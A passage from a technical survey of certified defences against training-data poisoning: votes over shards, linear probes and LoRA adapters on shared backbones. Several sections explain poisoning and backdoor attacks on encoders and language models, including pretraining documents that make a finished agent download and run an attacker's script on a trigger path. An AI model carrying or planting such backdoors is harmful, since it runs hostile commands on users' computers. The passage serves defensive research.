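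The number of shards, k, can also cause a leak. Suppose a trainer uses one shard for every 50 examples. With 5,049 examples there are 100 shards, and one more example makes 101. Since the shard number is the remainder after division by k, almost every example then moves to a different shard. The trainer therefore has to choose k without using the size of a dataset that the attacker can enlarge.

Training settings are a more common problem, because nearly everyone tunes them. Liu and colleagues, studying bagging on CLIP features, searched over 100 training lengths, five learning rates and seven subsample sizes, and kept the combination with the largest average certified radius on a validation set. If two combinations scored almost equally, one poisoned validation image could in principle change which was chosen, and all 1,000 heads would then train differently. Liu and colleagues assume the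 attacker can change only the training data, so they treat the validation images as clean. This is a strong assumption. For STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, they used 4,000 labelled validation images and only 5,000 training images. A trainer who can guarantee that 4,000 labelled images are clean might do better to train on them.

Even with a clean validation set, a poisoned training example can affect which learning rate is chosen, because comparing learning rates requires training heads on the fine-tuning data. Strictly speaking, the published radii hold only if one treats the chosen settings as fixed in advance. Ghitu and Wicker likewise chose a learning rate and an adapter scaling factor for each language model they certified. A single example will seldom change such a choice, and the effect on any one prediction is probably small, but the certificate is supposed to hold in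 the worst case.

The trainer can avoid this problem either by picking the settings on an unrelated dataset or by picking them separately for each head, using that head's shard and a trusted validation set. In the second case, a poisoned training example can still distort the choice, but only for one head. The same applies to early stopping, which ends training once validation accuracy stops improving.

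A shared warm start is more dangerous. To save time, a trainer might first fine-tune one adapter on all the data and then continue training a separate copy on each shard. Every head then begins from weights that depend on every example, and poisoning a small fraction of the data may be enough to put a backdoor in those weights. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned language models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or 90 in all, was enough for a trigger to work more than 90% of the time. When the poisoned model was then used as the reference model for a second stage of training, on human preferences, clean preference data deactivated the backdoor. Later training on clean shards may therefore repair a poisoned warm start, but a certificate cannot rely on it.

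Pseudo-labels can spread poison in a similar way. A trainer with few labelled examples may train a classifier on all of them, use it to label a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and add these to the shards. A poisoned example that shifts this classifier can change labels in every shard. Its effect stays within one shard if each head creates its own pseudo-labels using only the labelled examples in its own shard and the attacker cannot alter the unlabelled pool.

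### Features learned from the training images themselves

Levine and Feizi's Semi-Supervised DPA, described above, deliberately shares a feature extractor computed from the whole dataset. In the proof's notation, θ now depends on the images but not on the labels, so the voting theorem still covers changed labels. But an attacker who inserts, deletes or edits an image changes θ and may affect every head.

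The narrower guarantee allows much larger radii. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 shards, each linear classifier had about 50 labelled images and reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for complete networks trained from scratch on shards of that size. At least half of the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly with up to 392 training labels changed, compared with up to nine images inserted or deleted for the best version of ordinary Deep Partition Aggregation. On German traffic signs, the two figures were 176 and 20. Much of the gap comes from better features, but the methods also defend against different attacks. The Semi-Supervised guarantee does not cover an attacker who can add images to the training set.

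This gap matters in practice because an attacker can poison the unlabelled data used to pretrain the encoder. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi learned the features with SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give similar features to two random crops of the same picture. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this training method. The attacker joins a picture they want misclassified edge to edge with a picture from the desired wrong class, and adds many such composites to the unlabelled data. When one crop lands on the first picture and the other on the second, the encoder learns to give the two similar features.

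The experiments used encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 images and attacked one chosen picture in each of three later tasks. Poisoned images made up 1% of the data for each task. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on STL-10, 90% on face-mask detection, and 50% on satellite images. The attacker changed no labels and added no trigger to the chosen pictures.

If the trainer replaces the SimCLR features with features from an outside backbone such as CLIP, θ no longer depends on the fine-tuning images, so the vote's guarantee again covers inserted and edited images as well as changed labels. But the trainer then has to trust the data OpenAI used to train CLIP.

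### Can an attacker reach the pretraining data?

Researchers who certify heads on pretrained backbones generally state that they assume the backbone is not poisoned. Liu and colleagues assume that the encoder was trained "in non-adversarial settings". They acknowledge that encoders can be poisoned but consider this beyond the scope of their work, and they note that their certified radii do not cover CLIP's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues assume in FCert that the backbone comes from a trusted party such as OpenAI, Meta or Google, and leave compromised backbones to future work.

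Poisoned pretraining data matters even if it alters the features of only a few chosen inputs, because a certificate is meant to protect individual predictions and an attacker often cares about only a few inputs, such as their own loan application. The FCert paper also argues that the risk is limited, because known targeted attacks on pretraining data alter only a few such inputs and an untargeted attack would have to corrupt the whole pretraining set. Backdoors, however, affect far more than a few inputs. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) describes a way to plant one through the pretraining images alone. The attacker picks a class, say "dog", and needs about three pictures of it. Any later classifier that has "dog" among its classes then tends to give that label to pictures with the backdoor's trigger. On three such tasks, the attack worked about 90% of the time.

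An attacker can backdoor a model by altering a small part of its pretraining dataset. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) reports that Carlini and Terzis inserted a backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of one. For language models, the near-constant 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient made up only 0.00016% of their largest model's training text. They also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset, which is more than a thousand times the share those 250 documents made up.

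Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive later fine-tuning. When they planted a different backdoor and continued pretraining on clean text, it slowly weakened. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested survival of fine-tuning in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing. They stated, for example in a note about a software update, that file paths containing a certain company's name call for a particular command. The command downloads and runs the attacker's script.

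In the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, 92.7% of prompts with such a path produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, so the larger models were easier to attack. A trigger made of rare characters was much less effective, at 10.5% for the largest model. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the agents never issued the command and did about as well as agents built from clean models.

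The backdoor was also hard to detect before fine-tuning. It rarely worked in the pretrained models, which had not yet learned the format of a conversation, but it emerged when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned them on clean examples. A trainer who tested the backbone alone might therefore find nothing, then activate the backdoor by training clean adapters on it. Hu and colleagues didn't test a vote over adapters, but all the adapters would start from the same poisoned weights, so their errors could easily coincide.

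#### Is the fine-tuning data the weaker point?

A certificate should arguably cover the data most exposed to attack. Many people may contribute to a fine-tuning set, while only a few companies produce backbones.

This is a good argument about the weights, because an attacker can alter them only by being the provider, breaking into the provider's systems, or persuading the trainer to download a doctored copy. Jia and colleagues mention republishing the model on GitHub as one way to get a trainer to download such a copy. The trainer can guard against this by downloading from the provider and checking the file's cryptographic fingerprint.

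The argument that an attacker can't tamper with the data is much weaker for pretraining data, since anyone can publish text or images on the web. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning sets are easier to protect because they are often small enough to buy from a trustworthy source or clean by hand, while web crawlers collect pretraining data automatically. Hu and colleagues also describe the data used after pretraining as usually private, curated and safe, and Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may be unable to alter a handful of examples from a trusted source. However, Souly and colleagues note that companies often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less.

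How useful the certificate is depends on where the fine-tuning data come from. A spam filter that learns from user reports takes in data from anyone with an account, including spammers, so the certificate covers the most exposed part of the system. A hospital that trains probes on 500 scans labelled by its own staff benefits less, because the certificate covers data the hospital already controls, and it has no comparable guarantee for the backbone it downloaded.

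Attacking a particular lender through the backbone is also somewhat harder than attacking it through the fine-tuning data. An attacker who targets a lender this year cannot change a backbone whose training finished last year. They would also have to guess which backbone the lender will use and how its classifier will work, whereas a false loan record goes straight into the right dataset. However, one poisoned backbone can affect everyone who builds on it, so a single success is worth more.

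In principle, a vote can cover the pretraining data too. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu and colleagues pretrained 100 encoders on random subsamples of 500 images each, trained one classifier on each encoder, and took a vote. The attack then never succeeded, and the bagging certificate applied to the pretraining images. But accuracy on the later task fell from about 71% to 43% with CIFAR-10 as the pretraining data, and from about 64% to 42% with Tiny-ImageNet. The classifiers also no longer share a backbone, which removes the reason for using small heads. Since a partition vote can certify at most half as many changes as it has voters, protection against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 500 separately pretrained language models.

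### Inputs that carry a trigger

Unlike a backdoor in the backbone, a backdoor in the fine-tuning data is covered by the certificate, as long as the trainer counts the votes on the input that contains the trigger.

Suppose that adding a yellow square to the photograph with 70 votes for "truck", 20 for "car" and 10 for "ship" has no effect on heads trained on clean data. An attacker inserts ten poisoned examples, which land in ten different shards and train ten of the "truck" heads to vote "car" whenever the square is present. Without the square, the photograph still gets 70 votes for "truck" and has a radius of 25. With the square, "truck" wins by only 60 to 30, and the radius is 15, with ties going to "truck". The ten inserted examples are within this radius, so the vote of heads trained on the clean data would also have been "truck" for the photograph with the square.

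If the attacker had turned 30 of the "truck" heads instead, "car" would win by 50 to 40, with a radius of four. The attacker inserted more than four examples, so the guarantee would not apply. The radius of 25 for the plain photograph does not apply in either case, because it was computed for a different input. To protect against triggers, a service has to compute the radius for each input it receives.

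Liu and colleagues measured certified radii with a white 2×2-pixel patch in the corner of every test image. On STL-10, the average certified radius of the correctly classified images was 69.9 with the patch and 70.3 without it. The heads were trained on clean data, so the result shows only that such a small patch hardly affects CLIP's features. It doesn't show what would happen if someone had trained the backbone to recognise the patch.

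Other researchers leave backdoors out of their claims. Wang and colleagues exclude them from FCert's guarantee because a backdoor attacker changes the test input as well as the training data, and the certificate covers only changes to the training data. The disagreement is mostly about what the guarantee should compare. A poisoning certificate compares two classifiers on one input, and shows that the classifier trained on poisoned data gives the truck with the yellow square the same label as the one trained on clean data. A user worried about triggers also wants to know whether the truck gets the same label with and without the square. A poisoning certificate does not help if the trigger would mislead even a classifier trained on clean data, which is the situation a backdoored backbone creates. Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with a certificate against altered test inputs, which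 would cover the second comparison.

For a similar reason, Ghitu and Wicker restrict their guarantee to changes in the training data. They treat triggers as a possible consequence of such changes, not as a separate power of the attacker, and list triggered backdoors among the open problems. They still tested their vote against one, poisoning about 10% of a dataset of human preferences so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make a language model mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time in single models, but at most 5.7% of the time in a vote over 20 adapters.

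The certificate cannot explain this improvement, because with twenty heads it covers at most ten changes, and the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the dataset, enough to reach every shard. Ghitu and Wicker take the result as a sign that partitioning works better in practice than its worst-case guarantee suggests. That may be right, but they trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each adapter for only 250, so the adapters may have had too little training to learn the backdoor well.

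## What a certified radius measures

A certified radius applies to a single prediction, but papers summarise the radii for thousands of test inputs. They do this in different ways, and the choice of summary can determine which of two classifiers looks more robust.

Papers define the radius in two ways. Levine and Feizi, like Mohgaonkar and colleagues, give the largest number of changes that is provably safe. Ghitu and Wicker give the smallest number that might do harm, which is one more, so a radius of 25 in their paper would be 24 in most others.

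### Three ways to summarise the radii

For m test inputs, certified accuracy at r is

CA(r) = (number of correctly classified inputs with radius ≥ r) / m.

At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as r grows.

Levine and Feizi report median certified robustness, which is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. A wrong answer counts as a failure however large its radius, so this measure isn't the median of the radii.

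Liu and colleagues report the average certified poisoning size, which is the mean radius of the correctly classified inputs only.

Here are the radii of two invented classifiers on five test inputs.

| Test input | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | wrong (radius 28) |
| 5 | 4 | wrong (radius 20) |

The summaries disagree about which is better.

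| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poison | 100% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy at 5 | 80% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy at 20 | 0% | 40% |
| Median certified robustness | 8 | 3 |
| Average certified poisoning size | 8 | 19 |

A trainer who expects five poisoned examples should choose A, and one who expects twenty should choose B. B's average certified radius is more than twice A's, partly because B's two mistakes don't count against it.

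Real classifiers can also have a large certified radius despite low accuracy. On STL-10, Liu and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar raw pixels. It was right only 19.4% of the time, yet its average certified poisoning size was 36.6. Bagged neural networks trained from scratch were right 55.9% of the time, with an average certified poisoning size of 5.0.

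One partial remedy is to count each wrong answer as a radius of zero, which is the same as multiplying the average by the accuracy. The result equals the sum of CA(1), CA(2), CA(3) and so on, so it summarises the whole certified accuracy curve. It is 8 and 11.4 for the invented classifiers. On STL-10 it is 7.1 for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 2.8 for the bagged networks, so the classifier that is wrong four times in five still scores higher. In any average, a few very large radii can make up for many failures.

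The two versions are also easy to confuse. For bagged probes on CLIP, Liu and colleagues report an average of 68.8 in their introduction and 70.3 in their results table, and describe both as averages over correctly classified images. Accuracy is 97.9%, so counting wrong answers as zero would lower 70.3 to 68.8.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

The radius does not depend on the true label, so a unanimous wrong vote has the largest possible radius, as in the backdoored backbone example. A service can compute the radius of any new input from the votes alone, but it can measure certified accuracy only on inputs whose labels it knows.

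*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts stable predictions and stable correct predictions separately. With 50 networks trained on disjoint shards of CIFAR-10, 7,268 of 10,000 predictions had a radius of at least five, and 19% of those were wrong. Of the 5,320 with a radius of at least ten, 12% were wrong. A large radius was therefore some evidence that the label was right.

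On a two-class banking dataset with 20 simple Bayes classifiers, a larger certified radius did not indicate that a prediction was more likely to be correct. About 19% of the predictions with a radius of at least one were wrong, as were about 19% of those with a radius of at least five. The classifiers probably made the same mistakes, and more votes for a shared mistake only make it more stable. Heads on a frozen backbone all depend on the same pretrained network, so they may share mistakes too.

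### Comparison with a model that ignores the data

CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning data. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, set out the usual rule. The text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a truck" into a vector t_c for each class c, and the classifier picks the class whose vector best matches the image's features:

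prediction = the class c with the largest φ(x) · t_c.

This is zero-shot classification. The formula does not use the fine-tuning data, so poisoning them cannot change any prediction, and every prediction has an unlimited radius. A program that always answers "truck" also has an unlimited radius, and on a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius.

Let z be the backbone's zero-shot accuracy, which is also its certified accuracy at every radius. A vote over trained heads therefore offers a better guarantee at radius r only if CA(r) is greater than z. The guarantee stops being a reason to fine-tune at the radius where CA(r) drops to z. This comparison is an inference from the definition of the radius and doesn't come from a cited paper.

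Suppose a zero-shot model classifies three of the five invented inputs correctly, so that z is 60%. Classifier A's certified accuracy is higher than z up to a radius of six, equal to it at seven and eight, and lower from nine onwards. Classifier B's certified accuracy is never higher than z, even though its average certified poisoning size of 19 is much larger than A's.

Published radii for CLIP probes also need to be checked against zero-shot CLIP. Liu and colleagues compare the probes with linear classifiers and neural networks trained without CLIP, but not with zero-shot CLIP. Without poison, their bagged probes reach 97.9% accuracy on STL-10, 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 62.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, and certified accuracy cannot exceed these figures at any radius. If the same version of CLIP matches them zero-shot, the vote has no certified advantage, however large its radii. If CLIP falls a few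 points short, the vote can be ahead by at most that margin, and probably only at small radii.

Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 shards and trained an adapter on each. The adapters' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning (the zero-shot baseline). For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to switch the vote to another valid tool.

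We can't tell from these figures whether the vote is still better than the zero-shot model after 248 changes. If the median covers all the test prompts, at least half of the answers are stable under that many changes. Since 33% of the answers are wrong, the share that is both stable and right could be anywhere from 17% to 67%, a range that includes the zero-shot model's 40%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vote. Certified accuracy is a worst case that a real attack may not reach, whereas z is the zero-shot model's actual accuracy. A trainer who thinks an attack unlikely may reasonably prefer the vote's extra accuracy. Zero-shot classification is also not always possible, because it needs a backbone with a text encoder and classes that a phrase can describe. No phrase describes what distinguishes the applicants who will repay a loan. Lai and colleagues note that zero-shot accuracy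 is limited because the model gets no supervision on the task. The trainer also has to word the phrases without using the fine-tuning data, or an attacker could influence the choice.

Many classifiers fall between ignoring the data and relying on them. Levine and Feizi used a special form of their label-flipping defence to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. It was right 95.5% of the time, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. With nearly half the labels open to attack, the labels can hardly have done much more than determine which of two groups of images to call "1". Few-shot classifiers that use the class names alongside the examples also get part of their stability from information that the attacker can't change.

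### Counts and fractions

Papers usually state the radius as a number of examples, but some attackers are better described by the share of the data they control. The two measures can rank results differently. For bagged CLIP probes, Liu and colleagues report an average radius of 359 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and 70.3 on STL-10, which has 5,000. The CIFAR-10 radius is about five times as large in examples, but it is only 0.7% of the training data, compared with 1.4% for STL-10.

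Class size can also matter. Levine and Feizi point out that their median radius of 20 on German traffic signs, where a class averages about 900 images, is a much larger share of a class than their median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10, where a class has 5,000.

The number of poisoned examples is the right measure if the attacker must spend money or effort on each one, such as by forging a loan record or opening a user account. The fraction of the dataset is the right measure if the attacker controls a source that grows with the dataset. A dishonest contractor who supplies 1% of the images contributes 50 to a dataset the size of STL-10 and 500 to one the size of CIFAR-10. A radius of 70 on the smaller dataset covers this attack, but a radius of 359 on the larger one does not. If the trainer knows who supplied each example, it may be better to put all of a contractor's examples in the same shard.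 The radius is then a number of contractors, as long as nobody can pose as several.

Research on untargeted attacks often fixes the fraction of poisoned examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The best attacks raised a linear classifier's error by less than four percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits and by more than thirty points on the Enron emails. The same fraction can therefore do much more damage on one task than on another.

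*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) relates the two measures. Let N be the size of the dataset and n the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a given input correctly. The conjecture is that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate grows at most in proportion to N/n. A partition vote comes within a constant factor of this limit if its heads use that learner and classify the input with a clear margin. If each head needs 50 examples, a dataset of 5,000 allows 100 shards and a radius of at most 50, and a dataset of 50,000 allows 1,000 shards and a radius of at most 500. In both cases the limit is 1% of the data. Suya and colleagues point out that n is hard to determine in practice.

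More clean data raise the limit on a vote's radius only if the trainer uses them to create more shards. If the number of shards is fixed, the heads become more accurate but the maximum radius does not change. This does not conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean text, because they attacked single models trained on all the data.

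### One poisoned dataset for all test inputs

Ordinary certified accuracy assumes an attacker stronger than any real one. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole poisoning budget separately on each test input, for example by targeting the first photograph with ten poisoned examples and the second with ten different ones. In reality the trainer has one dataset, so the same ten examples have to work against every photograph. A collective certificate uses this constraint to limit the number of predictions that can fail together.

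Three heads and three photographs are enough to show the difference. All the photographs are of trucks.

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | truck | truck | car |
| Head 2 | truck | car | truck |
| Head 3 | car | truck | truck |

Each photograph gets the right label by two votes to one. Changing one vote can reverse any one of these results, so each radius is zero and certified accuracy against one poisoned example is 0%. But one poisoned example reaches only one head. If the attacker picks head 1, the labels of photographs 1 and 2 change to "car", while photograph 3 keeps its label because it still has the votes of heads 2 and 3. Whichever head the attacker picks, one photograph keeps its label, so collective certified accuracy is 33%. Ooi's Imperial College London thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, uses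 a similar example.

Chen and colleagues turn the idea into an optimisation problem. For disjoint shards, let a_i be 1 if the attacker changes shard i and 0 otherwise. Let v_i(x) be the vote of head i on input x, n_c(x) the number of votes for class c before the attack, and w the original winner. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. After the attack, w keeps at least

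n_w(x) − Σ a_i [v_i(x) = w]

votes, and a rival b has at most

n_b(x) + Σ a_i [v_i(x) ≠ b],

where both sums run over all the shards. The prediction on x can fail if, for some rival b, the second number is larger than the first, or equal to it when b would win the tie. The problem is to

choose a_1, …, a_k to maximise the number of test inputs that can fail, subject to a_1 + … + a_k ≤ r.

If the maximum is M, at least m − M of the m predictions stay the same after any r insertions and deletions. In the example, k and m are both 3, r is 1 and M is 2. To compute certified accuracy, one counts failures only among the correctly classified inputs.

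The problem is NP-hard, so solving it exactly is impractical for large test sets. Chen and colleagues instead split the test set into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the failures. The total is an upper limit on the failures a single attack can cause, because no attack can do more damage to a batch than the worst attack on that batch. Larger batches give stronger certificates but take longer to solve, and batches of one input give the ordinary certificate.

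On CIFAR-10 with 50 networks and ten insertions or deletions, the batched certificate raised certified accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1% without retraining. The gain grew with the attacker's budget, from 1.9 percentage points at the smallest budget Chen and colleagues tried to 4.6 points at a budget five times as large. But far more predictions were at risk at the larger budget. The certificate ruled out 10% of the possible failures there, compared with 27% at the smaller budget, because an attacker who can corrupt more shards has more ways to affect many inputs at once.

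Ooi reports larger gains for the same number of shards and the same budget, from 46.3% to 50.5% with batches of 100 images and to 54.3% with batches of 400. The thesis also extends the method to run-off elections and to heads that can each withstand a known number of poisoned examples. However, its optimisation problem counts every head on a poisoned shard as a changed vote, even one that was already voting for the rival. If the problem were solved as printed, there would be no survivors among the three photographs, so the computation behind the results must use more information about the votes than the formula shows. Until that is clear, it is safer to rely on Chen and colleagues' smaller gain.

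Both sets of results come from complete networks that often disagreed. Collective certificates help when different test inputs depend on different heads. If a good backbone makes all the heads agree on every input, an attacker who poisons any majority of the shards can change every prediction at once, and the collective certificate is no better than the ordinary one. Linear probes on strong features may therefore gain little from collective certificates.

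Lai and colleagues report a much larger difference for few-shot classifiers, but it reflects both a better classifier and a more exact way of counting. With four poisoned examples on CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, their collective method certified 94% of predictions as correct, compared with 37% for FCert. Their classifier is better because it also uses the class names, which FCert does not.

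A collective certificate also gives only the number of predictions that survive, not which ones. It guarantees that one of the three photographs is safe from a single poisoned example, but the owner of any particular photograph has no guarantee. Chen and colleagues consider an attack on the whole test set more harmful than an attack on one input, and their measure is the right one for a spammer who wants as many messages as possible to get through. A loan applicant needs only one wrong decision, so the test set has a single member and the collective certificate reduces to the ordinary radius.

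## How a shared backbone cuts the computing cost

A vote can certify at most half as many changes as it has voters, so a radius of 250 requires at least 500 voters. With a shared backbone, 500 voters may take little more computing power than a single network, but the saving depends on the kind of head.

### What the trainer pays once and what they pay k times

We measure computation in multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. Let F be the number of multiply-adds needed to pass one input through the network, and P the number of weights in the network. Let n be the number of fine-tuning examples and E the number of times training goes through them. A linear probe with d features and C classes has dC weights, ignoring the C offsets, and an adapter has q weights.

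Training consists of a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes changes to the weights. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines counts the operations for a weight matrix with N rows and N columns. The forward pass takes N² multiply-adds. The backward pass takes N² to carry the error signal to the layer below and another N² to compute the changes to the matrix, so full training takes 3N². Training a LoRA adapter of rank r still requires the first two steps, but replaces the third with fewer operations on the adapter's own small matrices, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. For N = 4,096 and r = 16, this is 67% of the multiply-adds in full training. The count excludes the operations that compare the words of a text with one another, which can be significant for long texts.

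A linear probe needs only a forward pass through the backbone. Computing the scores then takes dC multiply-adds, and computing the changes to its weights takes another dC. For disjoint shards, the approximate costs are as follows.

| Cost | k full networks | k linear probes | k LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (multiply-adds) | 3FEn | Fn + 2dCEn | 2FEn |
| Storage (weights) | kP | P + kdC | P + kq |
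| One prediction (multiply-adds) | kF | F + kdC | kF |

Training compute does not depend on the number of voters, because each example trains only one head. Ghitu and Wicker's 20 adapters took as many training steps in total as their single model. Overlapping subsets require more compute. A thousand bagged heads with 30 examples each process 30,000 examples in every round of training, six times the size of a 5,000-example dataset. With probes, this sixfold increase applies only to the small term 2dCEn, but with adapters it applies to nearly all the compute.

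For example, a backbone might need 4 billion multiply-adds per picture, about as many as the widely used image network ResNet-50, and each probe might have 1,024 features and ten classes. Over 100 rounds of training, full networks take 1.2 trillion multiply-adds per example, while probes take about 4 billion, a three-hundredth as many. For one prediction, 1,000 full networks take 4 trillion multiply-adds, while the backbone with 1,000 probes takes 4.01 billion. Together, the probes add about a quarter of one percent to the backbone's computation.

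These figures exclude the compute used to pretrain the backbone. That is reasonable when the trainer downloads a public model such as CLIP, but someone who had to pretrain a backbone for a single task could lose much of the saving.

### Linear probes: one pass through the backbone

The trainer runs each fine-tuning example through the backbone once, saves its feature vector, and uses the saved vectors for all later training. Reusing the vectors does not weaken the certificate, because each vector depends only on its own example and the frozen backbone. At two bytes per number, the vectors for the 5,000 training images of STL-10 take about 10 MB.

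To classify a new picture, the service can stack all the probes' weights into one matrix and multiply the picture's feature vector by it. For 1,000 probes and ten classes, the matrix has 10,000 rows and 1,024 columns, and each block of ten rows produces one probe's scores.

That matrix has 10.24 million weights, and the offsets add another 10,000. Together they would take 20.5 MB at two bytes per number, or 41 MB at four. Liu and colleagues measured 21.5 MB for 1,000 bagged probes on STL-10, which suggests two bytes per weight plus about a kilobyte of overhead per probe. They compared these probes with 1,000 copies of the CLIP encoder, each fully fine-tuned on its own subsample. The two ensembles had nearly the same accuracy and certified radii but needed very different amounts of resources.

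| 1,000 voters on STL-10 | Linear probes | Fully fine-tuned encoders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 141 seconds | 1,860 seconds | 13 |
| Time to classify the test images | 226 seconds | 2,970 seconds | 13 |
| Storage | 21.5 MB | 338,000 MB | 15,700 |

The storage ratio somewhat overstates the probes' advantage. The 21.5 MB cannot include the shared encoder, which the service also has to store, because each fine-tuned encoder takes up 338 MB. With one copy of the shared encoder added, the total is about 360 MB and the ratio is about 940.

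The time ratio, on the other hand, probably understates what probes can save. To classify 4,000 test images, the fine-tuned encoders made 4 million passes in 2,970 seconds, or about 1,350 per second. At that speed, the 4,000 passes needed for the probes would take three seconds. The probes themselves add 41 billion multiply-adds, about as much as ten more passes through the ResNet-50-sized backbone above. Most of the probes' 226 seconds was therefore probably overhead, such as loading and starting 1,000 small models one after another. Stacking the probes into a single matrix should avoid much of it.

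Faster training matters more when the trainer has to tune the settings. Liu and colleagues' search needed at least 35 training runs, even if each run could test every training length as it progressed. If each run took as long as the final one, the search would take about 80 minutes with probes and 18 hours with fine-tuned encoders.

Probes lose some of their advantage when there are many classes or when training uses data augmentation. For the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, 1,000 probes have about 205 million weights. At two bytes each, these take up 410 MB, more than a single fine-tuned encoder does. The probes still add only about 5% to the arithmetic of a prediction in the ResNet-50 example. Augmentation, which is common, means showing the network a freshly cropped or flipped version of each picture in every round of training. Each new version needs its own pass through the backbone, so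 the trainer has to either save the features of a few fixed versions or train without augmentation.

### Why adapters repeat the backbone's work

LoRA adapters share the backbone's weights but not most of its computation. In the first adapted layer, voter i computes

Wx + BᵢAᵢx.

The first term is the same for every voter, so the computer can calculate it once. The second term differs between voters, so the sum does too. The next layer therefore receives k different inputs and has to process each separately, even if it has no adapter. *Soft Specialists* (2026), a paper on ensembles of adapters, describes it as a saving that the layers without adapters are identical for all voters. This saves memory, but above the first adapter it doesn't reduce the number of multiplications.

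A trainer can add a single adapter's correction BA to W in advance, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. Doing this for k adapters would require storing k copies of the weights or merging again for every vote.

Adapters also save less storage than probes. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives the usual size of an adapter as about 1% of the model. In its example, each adapter is 2 GB and 500 of them take up 1 TB, which is five times the size of the backbone but a hundredth of the size of 500 full models. For a small backbone, the total is manageable. With a billion weights at two bytes each, 500 adapters at 1% each would take up 10 GB.

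### Sharing the lower layers or the prompt

A trainer can restore part of the sharing by adapting only the last layers. Everything below the first adapter is then the same for all voters, so the service computes it once. Ghitu and Wicker tried this with a 16-layer language model, freezing the first 13 layers and adapting the last three. If all layers take equal time, 500 voters need 13/16 of a pass once and 3/16 of a pass each, or about 95 full passes instead of 500. The predicted speed-up is therefore 5.3 times. They measured speed-ups of up to 5.9 times, but with lower accuracy and smaller radii.

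Training is also faster because the backward pass can stop at the lowest adapter. In principle the trainer could save the output of the frozen layers, as with probes, but for text this output takes far more space because the model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). With 2,048 numbers per token and 500 tokens per example, 50,000 examples would take about 100 GB at two bytes per number.

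With language models, voters could also share the work of processing the prompt. A model first processes the whole prompt and saves two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at every layer. It uses this key-value cache as it writes the answer. But an ordinary adapter changes the keys and values, so each voter has to process the prompt again and build its own cache.

Activated LoRA avoids this by switching the adapter on only after a set sequence of tokens near the end of the prompt. Up to that point the adapted model is identical to the backbone, so every adapter can use the backbone's cache. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, built this into vLLM, a program for running language models. In their tests the backbone answered a prompt, then an adapter assessed the answer. With prompts of 1,024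 tokens, the cache already held 84% of what the adapter's step needed, compared with none for ordinary adapters. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, the step ran up to 58 times faster. Each adapter got the same speed-up when five ran in parallel, a setup close to what a vote requires. Activated adapters need a higher rank than ordinary ones and do slightly worse on some complex tasks.

Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested whether ordinary adapters could use the backbone's cache without retraining. On a model of 1.7 billion parameters with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, an adapter produced its first token in 30 milliseconds when the cache was already built and 486 milliseconds without it. Building the cache took 417 milliseconds, but it only had to be done once. Twenty voters running one after another would therefore need about one second for their first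 tokens instead of almost ten. These times cover the full vote if each voter answers with a one-token class label.

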